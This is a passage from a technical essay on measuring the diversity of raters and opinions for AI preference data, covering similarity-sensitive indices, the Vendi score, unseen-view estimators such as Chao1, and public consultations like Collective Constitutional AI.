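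Accounting for similarity can also reverse a diversity ranking. Leinster and Cobbold used counts of six butterfly species in an Ecuadorian rainforest. At order 2, the canopy has 3.68 effective species and the understory 3.21. But one genus makes up 72% of the butterflies in the canopy and 41% in the understory. If species in the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the figures become 2.43 for the canopy and 2.84 for the understory.

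### The Vendi score

Leinster and Cobbold's measure usually starts from a list of types and their shares. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, starts from individual items, such as responses or written reasons. For n items, an analyst makes an n × n table of similarities, divides every entry by n, and calculates the table's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it does not change, apart from possibly reversing it. With a suitable similarity function, the eigenvalues λᵢ are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the Hill formula:

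VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The original Vendi score used order 1, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended it to other orders and proved that the result is an ordinary Hill number when any two items are either identical or completely different. For example, seven copies of one response and three of another give eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.3, with the rest zero. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) interprets a score of v as the diversity of v completely dissimilar samples.

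For the four replies, each pair contributes a small table with 0.25 on the diagonal and 0.225 elsewhere. Multiplying this table by the vector (1, 1) gives 0.475 × (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 0.025 × (1, −1). The eigenvalues for both pairs together are therefore 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025. The larger ones represent what the members of each pair share, and the smaller ones represent how they differ. At order 1, the score is

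exp(−2 × (0.475 ln 0.475 + 0.025 ln 0.025)) = 2.44

| Order | Ordinary Hill number | Leinster–Cobbold | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.11 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.11 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.11 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.11 | 2.21 |
| ∞ | 4 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

The Vendi score counts the small difference within each pair as a separate, rare type. At order 0, that difference has as much weight as the contrast between resting and working, and at infinite order it has none. Leinster and Cobbold's measure doesn't count the difference separately. It depends only on how ordinary each reply is, and all four are equally ordinary.

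At order 2, the two measures have a simple relationship. The sum of a symmetric matrix's squared eigenvalues equals the sum of its squared entries, so the Vendi score is

VS₂ = n² / Σ Kᵢⱼ²

where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between items i and j. This is Leinster and Cobbold's measure with every similarity squared. Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81, which raises the score for the four replies from 2.11 to 2.21.

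The gap can be much larger when many items have a little in common. Suppose 100 raters each give a different reason, and every pair of reasons has a similarity of 0.3 because they all discuss the same response. Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 3.3, and adding more reasons with the same similarity could never raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The Vendi score gives about 45 at order 1 and 10 at order 2. A figure such as "3.3 effective views" or "45 effective views" therefore means little without the name of the measure and the typical similarity between unrelated reasons.

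Low orders of the Vendi score can also miss rare types. Pasarkar and Dieng examined simulations of a molecule that spent about 1% of its time in one shape. When they removed the samples with that shape, the score changed noticeably at orders 0.5 and 1 but barely at very low or very high orders. High orders give little weight to anything rare, while very low orders also count the many small variations within the common shapes. Written reasons would pose the same problem, because people rarely word the same point identically and an order 0 score would count almost every wording as a new view.

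### Who decides what is similar?

One objection to both measures is that someone has to choose the similarities. Leinster and Cobbold admit that their value of 0.5 for butterflies in the same genus was arbitrary, but they reply that leaving similarity out is also a choice, since it assumes that different species have nothing in common. They also argue that diversity depends on which characteristics matter. Strains of a malaria parasite may be almost identical across the whole genome but differ greatly in the part that affects the immune response, so a researcher interested in immunity should compare only that part.

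This is a good defence of using similarity, but it doesn't protect against choosing whichever similarities give a convenient answer. Even the conversion from distances matters. Leinster and Cobbold suggest the formula

Zᵢⱼ = exp(−u × dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two types and u is a constant. If u is ten times larger, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.35, and the four replies score 2.97 instead of 2.11 although nobody has changed a word. Chambon and Fraix-Burnet (2025), in *The Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index as a Criterion for Sub-Clustering*, used this formula to decide which groups of galaxy spectra to divide further. They note that both the distance and the constant depend on the data and the purpose of the study.

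The choice of measure is especially important for rare views. Suppose 95% of raters hold one view, 5% hold another, and the two views have a similarity of 0.5. At order 0, an ordinary Hill number and the Vendi score are both 2. Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 1.07, because the rare view resembles one that almost everyone holds. With their measure, choosing a low order therefore doesn't guarantee that a rare view will count.

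Someone who holds the rare view may see a larger difference between two responses than the developer does. Two condolence messages could be identical except for one sentence, which mentions prayer only in the first message. A developer might call them near-duplicates, while a religious rater might consider that sentence the whole point. As a sensible precaution, the developer can ask both raters who hold the rare view and raters who don't how similar the messages are, and fix the similarity values before calculating diversity.

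### What a benchmark of text embeddings found

Asking people to compare every pair of texts soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 texts make almost half a million pairs. Researchers usually use text embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates for a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures that use embeddings.

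They built sequences of five datasets in which only one of Stirling's three properties increased, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Every dataset had 10,000 items. To increase variety, for example, they raised the number of topics from 10 to 50 while keeping the topics equally common. Some datasets contained artificial points with a known structure, and others contained sentences from Wikipedia. They scored each measure by the rank correlation between its ordering and the correct one, where 1 is perfect.

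Six measures ranked the artificial datasets almost perfectly on all three properties, but none did so on real sentences. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and summarises its structure, did best on the sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the order 1 Vendi score. Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy for general use, followed by the Vendi score, but suggest other measures when the main interest is variety or disparity.

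They advise against using the average distance between pairs of texts, the most common measure of this kind. On real sentences, its average correlation was about half that on the artificial data. One likely reason is that it has the same ceiling as the Gini–Simpson index. With equally common topics, the chance that two random texts have different topics rises only from 97.5% to 98% as the number of topics goes from 40 to 50, and noise can easily hide such a small change.

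The warning also applies to Leinster and Cobbold's measure at order 2. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the measure is the reciprocal of the average similarity, so it ranks datasets of equal size in the same order as the average distance does. Expressing diversity as an effective number makes it easier to interpret but cannot correct a wrong ranking.

The results also depended on the embedding. As Su and colleagues expected, an embedding designed to capture writing style could not detect differences in meaning. But results also varied among embeddings designed to capture meaning. With one, the average distance did poorly on both variety and balance. With another it did reasonably well on both, and with a third it did well only on balance.

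Wikipedia topics are also easier to tell apart than rival answers to the same question. An embedding that separates prisons from mathematics may still place religious and secular condolences close together, because both are about grief. Su and colleagues recommend checking that an embedding responds to the kind of difference being measured. The responses that Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand for their survey would be suitable for this check. A useful embedding should place a traditional and a secular answer to the same prompt further apart than two paraphrases of either one.

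## The 2023 public constitution: estimating views not yet voiced

A similarity matrix or an embedding can compare only views people have already expressed. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, but another thousand people would surely have thought of others. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed from how many it recorded only once or twice. Researchers can apply the same formulas to opinions by counting each distinct view as a species, but the estimate depends heavily on how they sort the statements into views and on whether participants had read one another's statements.

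### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with feedback from an AI model, uses a list of principles called a constitution. The feedback model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as being respectful. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution, and the company wanted to see what the public would write instead.

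In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults representative of the US by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because pilot participants without that background had often submitted off-topic text. The results are therefore little evidence of the views of Americans who had not followed the subject.

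Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The researchers started the list with 21 statements of their own, and each participant normally had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each. Huang and colleagues give the average per person as 34, but that is the average per submitted statement.

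Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275 statements. Some rejected statements expressed genuine views, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and the score multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement:

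score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. One that 97% of group A and 70% of group B support scores only 0.68. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. If the groups were equally large, at least 85% of participants had to agree with a statement for it to pass. After merging overlapping statements, they had 75 principles.

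Under this score, either group can block a statement that the other likes, but a minority can't add one. "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should have emotion" failed for lack of support. Other statements failed because the groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues give two examples, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the researchers' own 21 starting statements, so they don't show what dissenting participants wrote.

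None of the rejected statements influenced the training. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using the more popular ones more often. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But its answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to answer more often.

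### Larger consultations in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, a document about how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Without reading the document, participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. That average doesn't show whether the disagreement came from a consistent minority. The company focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with one another for future research, so the exercise, like the public constitution, collected a wide range of opinions but kept mainly the popular ones.

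Anthropic has since asked far more people for their views. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. Claude then assigned each person's main wish to one of nine categories. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans, who chose their hopes from a list of 17 and their worries from a list of 20. A survey with fixed lists can show how common each listed hope or worry is, but it cannot reveal any that are not listed.

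### Estimating what a sample missed

Suppose a consultation collects 1,000 answers to an open question, and a coder sorts them into 120 views. Forty views appear once and 16 appear twice. Ecologists call these two counts f1 and f2.

One way to judge how complete the list is would be to see how quickly it grew. Hurlbert's expected number of types, which earlier gave the average number of countries on a small panel, also gives the average number of views in a smaller set of answers. Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction. If view i appears nᵢ times among n answers, the expected number of views in a random subset of m answers is

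S(m) = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the subset leaves out view i.

In an earlier example, ten raters gave four different reasons for their choices: four mentioned accuracy, three tone, two length and one a cultural reference. A random sample of five of those answers has a 2%, 8%, 22% and 50% chance of missing each reason, respectively, so it would contain 3.17 reasons on average. Another exercise that found three reasons in five answers would therefore be about as varied, even though it found one fewer reason.

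Now take one answer at random out of the 1,000. The list of views gets shorter only if nobody else expressed the same view, which is true of 40 answers in 1,000. Looked at the other way round, the last answer to arrive had about a 4% chance of adding a new view, and the next one should have about the same chance. This is the reasoning behind the estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

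coverage = 1 − f1/n = 1 − 40/1,000 = 96%

Coverage of about 96% means that if the consultation continued, about 96% of new answers would repeat one of the 120 views already on the list. It does not measure what share of all existing views the list contains.

The estimate is surprisingly accurate for such a simple method. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reports a bound which implies that, with 1,000 answers, the estimate's average error in one direction is at most 0.2 percentage points. The error due to chance is larger, with a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way by the usual large-sample formula. Lee and Böhme found more accurate estimators by computer search, but these reduced the mean squared error by only about a fifth.

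Estimating the number of missing views is harder. Call that number f0. If a view has share p, the chance that n answers never mention it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected counts are

f0 = Σ (1 − p)ⁿ

f1 = Σ n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

f2 = Σ ½ n(n − 1) p² (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums, links the three:

(f1/n)² ≤ f0 × 2f2 / (n(n − 1))

Rearranging it gives a minimum for f0, which is f1²/(2f2) multiplied by (n − 1)/n. That last factor is almost 1, so the ecological statistician Anne Chao's estimator, known as Chao1, leaves it out:

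total views ≥ observed views + f1²/(2f2) = 120 + 1,600/32 = 170

At least 50 views are therefore missing. Coverage can still be 96% because the missing views are rare. If exactly 50 are missing and they share the remaining 4% equally, fewer than one person in a thousand would express each of them.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to prompt fragments that change a language model's behaviour. It uses a variant that replaces the last term with f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), which still works when no type appears exactly twice. For the 1,000 answers, this variant gives 46 missing views instead of 50.

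### Why the total stays unknown

Chao1 gives a minimum because the inequality becomes an equality only when all views are equally common. In practice, the estimate is close to the true total when the views voiced once or twice are about equally rare. If some are much rarer than others, the true total can be far higher. Each of the following populations would produce, on average, about 40 views voiced once and 16 voiced twice.

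| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare views | 111, each with a 0.08% share | 59 with 0.2% each and 2,400 with 0.001% each |
| Voiced once in 1,000 answers | 40 | 40 |
| Voiced twice | 16 | 16 |
| Never voiced | 50 | 2,384 |
| New views in the next 1,000 answers | 27 | 31 |
| New views in the next 9,000 answers | 50 | 212 |

The two populations have enormously different total numbers of views, but they would supply nearly the same number of new views in the next 1,000 answers. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates the question of how much there is to discover from the question of how much the next sample will reveal. A developer deciding whether to extend a consultation usually needs to answer only the second.

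For a second sample r times as large as the first, the classic Good–Toulmin estimator predicts

r f1 − r² f2 + r³ f3 − …

new types. When r is 1, the series is 40 − 16 + f3 and so on, which usually settles down. When r is 3, it begins 120 − 144 + 27 f3 − 81 f4, so one view more or less among those voiced four times changes the prediction by 81. Other estimators can look somewhat further ahead, but long-range predictions require an assumption about how rare the rarest types are. Eriksson recommends a simple formula for cases where the shares follow a power law. It predicts about 139 new views in the next 9,000 answers, between the figures for populations A and B, and the 1,000 answers give us little basis for choosing among the three.

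Haegeman and colleagues concluded in 2013 that no one can reliably estimate richness from a sample, but that one can reliably estimate diversity at order 1 and above, which gives rare types less weight. Suppose the 120 voiced views alone have an effective number of 60 at order 1 and 40 at order 2. The table shows how diversity changes when the missing 4% is split equally among different numbers of unvoiced views.

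| Unvoiced views | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 170 | 70.5 | 43.3 |
| 500 | 620 | 77.3 | 43.4 |
| 2,400 | 2,520 | 82.3 | 43.4 |

Richness rises almost fifteenfold from the first row to the last, while the order 2 figure barely changes. Order 1 is less stable than order 2, since it rises by 17% and would vary more if coverage were lower. Richness gives rare views the most weight, but nobody can estimate it well, which is a problem for anyone who cares most about those views.

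### Comparing consultations at equal coverage

Larger samples usually contain more types, so before comparing two samples, ecologists often use rarefaction to reduce the larger one to the size of the smaller. In 2012, Chao and Jost argued for comparing samples at equal coverage instead.

Suppose one country has 50 equally common views on a question and another has 100. Collecting 50 answers from each would reveal 31.8 and 39.5 views on average, so the second country would appear only 24% more diverse despite having twice as many views. This happens because 50 answers cover 64% of opinion in the first country but only 39% in the second. Raising the second country's coverage to 64% takes about 100 answers, which would reveal 63.6 views on average, exactly twice as many as in the first.

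Equal sample sizes make a varied population look more like a uniform one. At equal coverage, each country's list of views accounts for the same share of what people there would say. A developer could also use coverage to decide when to stop collecting answers, for example once it reaches 95% in each country. Countries with more varied opinions would then get larger samples. A comparison between two countries is fair only if the same person or program sorts both sets of answers in the same way.

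### Where opinions differ from species

People who code opinions misclassify them much more often than ecologists misidentify butterflies, and the formulas are very sensitive to one kind of mistake. A coder who fails to recognise an unusual wording of a common view and files it as new creates a false singleton. The table adds such errors to the 1,000 answers, assuming that the misfiled answers all belonged to common views.

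| Answers wrongly filed as new views | Observed views | Coverage | Estimated missing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 96% | 50 |
| 10 | 130 | 95% | 78 |
| 20 | 140 | 94% | 113 |

A 2% error rate more than doubles the estimated number of missing views but lowers coverage by only two points. The coder can just as easily make the opposite mistake and file a genuine singleton under the nearest common view. If the coder does this to half of the 40 genuine singletons, the estimate falls from 50 missing views to about 13. Having two people code the same answers independently would at least show how often this happens. Huang and colleagues had three people merge the public's statements separately and then settle their differences.

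Even perfectly consistent coders have to decide how finely to divide opinion. Participants in the 2023 exercise submitted six similar statements about avoiding harm, including that the AI should discourage self-harm, that it should not show people how to harm themselves, and that it should not hurt humans. The researchers reduced the six to three principles, but someone else could reasonably have kept all six or merged them into one.

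If a coder treated every distinct wording as a new view, and no two people wrote exactly the same sentence, f1 would equal n and coverage would be zero. Using only nine categories, however, can make a survey look complete. Each of Anthropic's nine categories of hopes contains thousands of people, so coverage is 100% and the Chao1 estimate includes no unseen categories. The effective number of categories at order 2 is 8.1 out of a possible nine, which mostly reflects how Anthropic drew the categories.

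Such broad categories can hide large differences. "Personal transformation" accounts for 13.7% of the people interviewed, and 5% of that group wanted a romantic connection with AI. That is about 550 people, grouped with those who wanted better physical health or to change their habits. For a chatbot's rules, two statements could reasonably count as different if they would lead a developer to write different instructions. People will apply that test differently, so it helps to calculate coverage with both a coarse and a fine set of categories.

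A more basic problem is that, unlike butterfly catches, the statements people submitted could depend on those already collected. Polis participants had to vote on other people's statements before writing their own, partly to reduce duplicates. Someone who found their opinion already on the list could vote for it instead of submitting it again. A view shared by 500 people might then appear only once among the proposals, so a singleton on Polis is not necessarily a rare view. Reading other statements can also prompt people to write variations on a familiar theme instead of raising something new.

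The moderators then removed many of the remaining duplicates, which the formulas rely on. Huang and colleagues did not estimate how many views they had missed, but a rough calculation is possible because they list the statements they merged. Of the 75 principles, about 49 appear to come from a single statement and 14 from two, out of some 113 statements in all. Applying the formulas to these counts gives a coverage of 57% and at least 86 missing principles. Neither figure is a believable estimate of what the public had left to say, because the moderators had already deleted duplicates and the researchers had dropped every statement without broad support.

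Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the team removed duplicates partly because it did not know how training would work with a long and repetitive constitution. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping them might have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is unsure whether it made the right choice. A team estimating unheard views can keep the repetitions for that calculation and still remove them from the constitution. Anthropic published the data from before and after processing, so an analyst could code the original submissions.

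The votes are a better measure of how common each view is, since most readers may support a statement that only one person proposed. But votes can't reveal a view nobody has proposed. To estimate coverage on a platform like Polis, the organisers could ask people to write down their views before showing them anyone else's. OpenAI's participants came closer to this because they explained their rankings individually, though they responded to prompts OpenAI had selected and scored some ready-made criteria as well as writing their own.

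The estimates should also count people rather than statements. If one person submits two versions of an eccentric idea, it no longer counts as a singleton, although it has only one known supporter. Eriksson describes the same problem with butterflies, which tend to appear with others of their species, and suggests treating each day's catch as the independent unit. In a consultation, that unit would be everything one person submitted.

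### Do simulated participants add new opinions?

Asking a language model to play a thousand people would cost much less than recruiting them. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested whether simulated people produce a wider range of opinions. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions, either as themselves or as 20 invented people. A program split the answers into separate opinions and grouped those with similar embeddings.

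Giving the model a one-sentence occupation, such as "elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in diversity. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and made some models' opinions less varied. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect when it wrote each answer separately. A similar instruction worked better for Zhang and colleagues, who asked for four responses at once.

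Increasing the number of invented people from five to 20 barely changed the average distance between opinions. But when Yao divided the 20 at random into four groups of five, 59–82% of the opinion clusters in one group had no close match in another. Both results would make sense if the extra participants mainly add rare opinions. A count of clusters includes these, but average distance, like other order 2 measures, barely reflects them.

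Yao concludes that adding more invented people expands the range of opinions more than describing each one in greater detail. That may be right, but the unmatched clusters are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Suppose a model can produce 200 equally common opinions on a question, and two groups of characters each express 50 drawn at random, with repeats allowed. On average, 78% of the distinct opinions in one group would be missing from the other, even though both draw from the same 200. Fifty is realistic because the 20 most detailed characters produced about 204 opinions per question, or about 51 for every five characters.

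Yao did check how many clusters go unmatched by chance. Splitting the answers that models gave without a character into random halves left about 30% unmatched. But each half contained around 169 opinions, and larger samples overlap more. In the example with 200 opinions, increasing the group size from 50 to 169 would reduce the unmatched share from 78% to 43%. A fairer check would compare groups of five characters with equally small sets of answers from a single character.

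Letting simulated people read one another's answers removed much of the benefit of giving them different characters. Compared with answers generated without a specific character, the most detailed characters produced 46% more opinion clusters when they answered separately, but only 15% more when five of them held a discussion. Yao used rarefaction to adjust these counts for the number of opinions in each set.

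Simulated participants agreed even faster when they had to write something together. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents representing simulated Americans drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead. In that task, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the result.

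In another experiment, 746 real people tried the budget task. They would rather have an agent speak for them than give their views to a single AI system, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them. An agent that has interviewed a real person can at least pass on a view that the model would not have produced without the interview.

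Invented participants have no such source of new views. Yao did not compare the invented participants' opinions with those of real people, so some of the additional clusters may be opinions that hardly anyone holds. Good–Turing coverage wouldn't reveal the problem, because it applies only to the population that supplied the answers. A thousand simulated answers could reach 99% coverage of what the model tends to generate and still omit a view that one real person in ten would have raised.

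## Which index fits which purpose

Each of the six cases so far produced a different table of counts. The order that matters most depends on what a developer wants to know, and every index leaves out something that could affect the decision.

| Case | Types | What was counted | Order that matters most | What the index left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Countries | Participants | No single one: 74 birth countries at order 0, 9.55 at order 2 | Language, education and fit with any population |
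| Anthropic's 2022 data | Raters | Comparisons | 2 | Whether busy raters differ from the rest |
| DICES | Safety labels | Raters' labels on a conversation | 2, the basis of agreement scores | Whether the same people keep dissenting |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness ratings, split by region | Raters' ratings of a comment | 1, where within-group diversity can't exceed the total | Which regions objected, and to what |
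| Community Alignment | Responses on offer | The four responses to a prompt | Similarity matters more than the order | How many people hold each value |
| Public constitution | Distinct views | Statements people submitted | 0, reported with coverage | How many people supported each view |

### From purpose to measure

A developer who wants a precise average preference should count judgements per rater and report order 2, which reflects how reliable that average is.

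Order 2 diversity is a poor choice for a developer who wants to hear every view. Suppose a consultation finds ten views with 9.9% of the answers each and ten more with 0.1% each. Deleting the rare views halves richness, from 20 to 10, but lowers order 2 diversity only from 10.2 to 10. Richness suits this purpose better, and coverage estimates the share of people's answers that would match views already found.

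The relevant richness is that of the combined list, not of each group's list. Sarkar (2010), in *Diversity*, explains why with an example of three habitats, of which a conservation agency can protect only two. Two of the three are rich in species but share most of them, while the third has fewer species, all unique to it. The agency should protect the third habitat and one of the others. Similarly, suppose one group of raters has voiced 50 views. A second group that voices 50 views, 45 of them already on the list, adds five, while a group with only ten views, all new, adds ten.

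No diversity index measures how closely a rater pool matches a population. Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a country's population. A simple measure of mismatch is the share of raters a developer would have to replace to give the pool the same percentages.

| Makeup of the pool | Effective groups, order 2 | Raters to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.17 | 0% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 2.17 | 50% |
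| 34%, 33%, 33% | 3.00 | 26% |

The top two pools have the same diversity profile, but one matches the population exactly and the other matches it poorly. The most diverse pool falls between them in how closely it matches the population.

Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, call an even spread "egalitarian" diversity and a match with a population "representative" diversity. They add a "normic" sense, in which a group is diverse if few of its members belong to the category people treat as the norm. Their example is a 2017 Sikh festival in Vancouver. The crowd was not diverse in the egalitarian sense, because most of it was Sikh. It could be diverse in the representative sense if it included the main Sikh sects in the same proportions as North America's Sikh community. It was diverse in the normic sense, because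 most Canadians are Christian and few of those present were.

The normic sense is common in everyday speech. A company that usually hires Americans might call an all-Kenyan rater pool diverse, although every Hill number for the pool's countries would be 1.

### Diversity relative to a target

*Diversity as Majorization* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) extends majorization, which normally favours equal shares, to any target composition. Its example is a group of nine people with low, middle and high incomes. If each income level accounts for a third of the population, the target is (3, 3, 3). Replacing one middle-income member of the group (1, 4, 4) with a low-income person produces (2, 3, 4), which is closer to the target and therefore more diverse. But if one-ninth of the population has a low income and four-ninths have each of the others, the target is (1, 4, 4), so a group with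 exactly that composition is more diverse than (2, 3, 4).

Ordinary diversity indices can compare groups against any target if the equal share minus the target count is first added to each category's count. For the target (1, 4, 4), the equal share is 3, so the adjustments are +2, −1 and −1. The group (1, 4, 4) becomes (3, 3, 3), and (2, 3, 4) becomes (4, 2, 3). The diversity of order 2 is then 3 for the group that matches the target and 2.79 for the other.

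Some pairs of groups still cannot be ranked, as with ordinary majorization. But Echenique and colleagues prove that when an institution chooses a fixed number of people from those available, the best groups it can choose are all equally diverse, and each is strictly more diverse than any other group it could choose. These best groups also maximise every index in a broad class, which includes adjusted versions of Shannon entropy, the Gini–Simpson index and the Berger–Parker index.

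In one example, an institution picks six people from eight, and three combinations of types tie for best on all three indices. Entropy ranks one of the inferior combinations above another, the Berger–Parker index reverses that order, and the Gini–Simpson index scores the two equally. The choice of index therefore matters much less to a developer recruiting a new panel, with a fixed size and an agreed target, than to one comparing two existing panels.

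The result also leads to a recruitment rule. For each type, the institution finds the smallest and largest number of members of that type across the best groups. These two numbers never differ by more than one. The institution reserves the smaller number of places for the highest-ranked people of that type, then fills the remaining places by rank without exceeding the larger number for any type. A developer could rank candidates by the quality of their earlier work.

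The ordering can favor a pool that leaves out a small group. It measures gaps in number of people, so a shortfall of two counts the same whatever the group's size. If the target for 100 raters is (2, 49, 49), the ordering rates a pool of (0, 50, 50), which has no one from the smallest group, as more diverse than (2, 51, 47). Echenique and colleagues chose this method because institutions adjust groups by swapping one person for another. A developer who wants to protect small groups should set a minimum number for each before applying the ordering.

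Someone must also decide which population to match. The possibilities in *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) include a product's users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Dai describes poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Even with a perfect match, the majority view in a rater pool could therefore reverse depending on which of these populations the developer chose.

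### Choosing a panel by its diversity

In *Maximizing Index Diversity in Committee Elections*, Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik (2026) study how to maximize diversity when voters' preferences limit the choice of committee. Each candidate has one label, such as a project's subject, and voters approve as many candidates as they like. An algorithm then looks for the most diverse committee whose total approval is not too far below the maximum.

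With three labels and ten places, a split of (4, 3, 3) is best by every index. If votes rule it out, the indices may rank the alternatives differently. Richness is higher for (8, 1, 1) than for (5, 5, 0), but entropy and the Gini–Simpson index are higher for (5, 5, 0). Böhm and colleagues propose a new index that ranks committees first by the number of labels present at least once, then by the number present at least twice, and so on. One advantage is that voters can easily see why one committee beat another.

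For committees of up to five people, entropy, the Gini–Simpson index and the new index always agree on which committee is more diverse. A developer assembling the small panels usual for preference data can therefore use any of the three without changing how the panels rank.

Böhm and colleagues tested the method on 687 elections, mostly votes on how to spend public money. The ten most approved candidates had, on average, about 70% of the best possible diversity by Simpson's index and 80% by the other indices. Accepting a total score 10% below the maximum raised these averages by 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on the index and voting rule. Accepting even lower scores increased diversity further, but by smaller amounts.

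These percentages partly depend on the scale of each index. If the maximum is ten equally common labels, 80% of the maximum entropy corresponds to 6.3 effective labels, or 63% of the maximum number. The experiments also involved public projects, not raters, but they suggest that developers who insist on the highest-scoring raters may give up diversity they could keep with little loss of quality.

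### What the raters are there to do

The right kind of diversity also depends on why a developer consults people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) identifies three roles for raters in training on preference data, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can extend the designers' own judgement to more cases than they have time for. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they can have authority, like a small legislature, so that their decisions give the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees.

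Coyne says what kind of pool each role requires but does not assign diversity measures to the roles. The measures in the last column below are based on the distinctions made earlier in this section.

| Role | Diversity the role requires | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | None for its own sake | Agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts, including harms | Relevant expertise and a wide range of experience | Richness and coverage |
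| Evidence about public opinion | A pool that resembles the public | Distance from a target |
| Authority | A random, representative pool, perhaps with guaranteed influence for small groups | Distance from a target, with minimum numbers |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits the extension role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne thinks demands for demographic diversity are misplaced in such a project. One can still object to a company relying on its own judgement for a particular question, but hiring more varied people to imitate that judgement would not address the objection.

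Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, which Coyne takes as a sign that it wanted evidence. But its Slack discussions with the raters mixed its judgements with theirs. Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat". Recruiting people for their different experiences of harm and then averaging their answers would be a more serious example.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers can reasonably decide a chatbot's tone, but people with relevant knowledge should answer a question about a drug dose. Judgments about offensiveness should draw on evidence about community standards, and a representative body with real authority should handle political controversies. Separate procedures cost more, and the developer still has to decide how much each should influence the model.

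How to interpret agreement scores also depends on the raters' role. Low agreement is a warning sign when raters are all supposed to apply the same policy, but high agreement may be one when they are supposed to represent a divided public.

### The case for extra weight

Oversampling a small group, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would give, makes its views easier to measure. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and 30% of its members object to a response. A proportional sample of 1,000 people includes about 50 of them, so the estimate of their objection rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. If 300 of the 1,000 people come from the group, the margin falls to about five points.

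The developer can still give the group a 5% weight in the overall average. This lowers the effective sample size for that average from 1,000 to about 771. Oversampling therefore lets a developer measure a group's preferences more precisely without giving the group more weight in the overall average.

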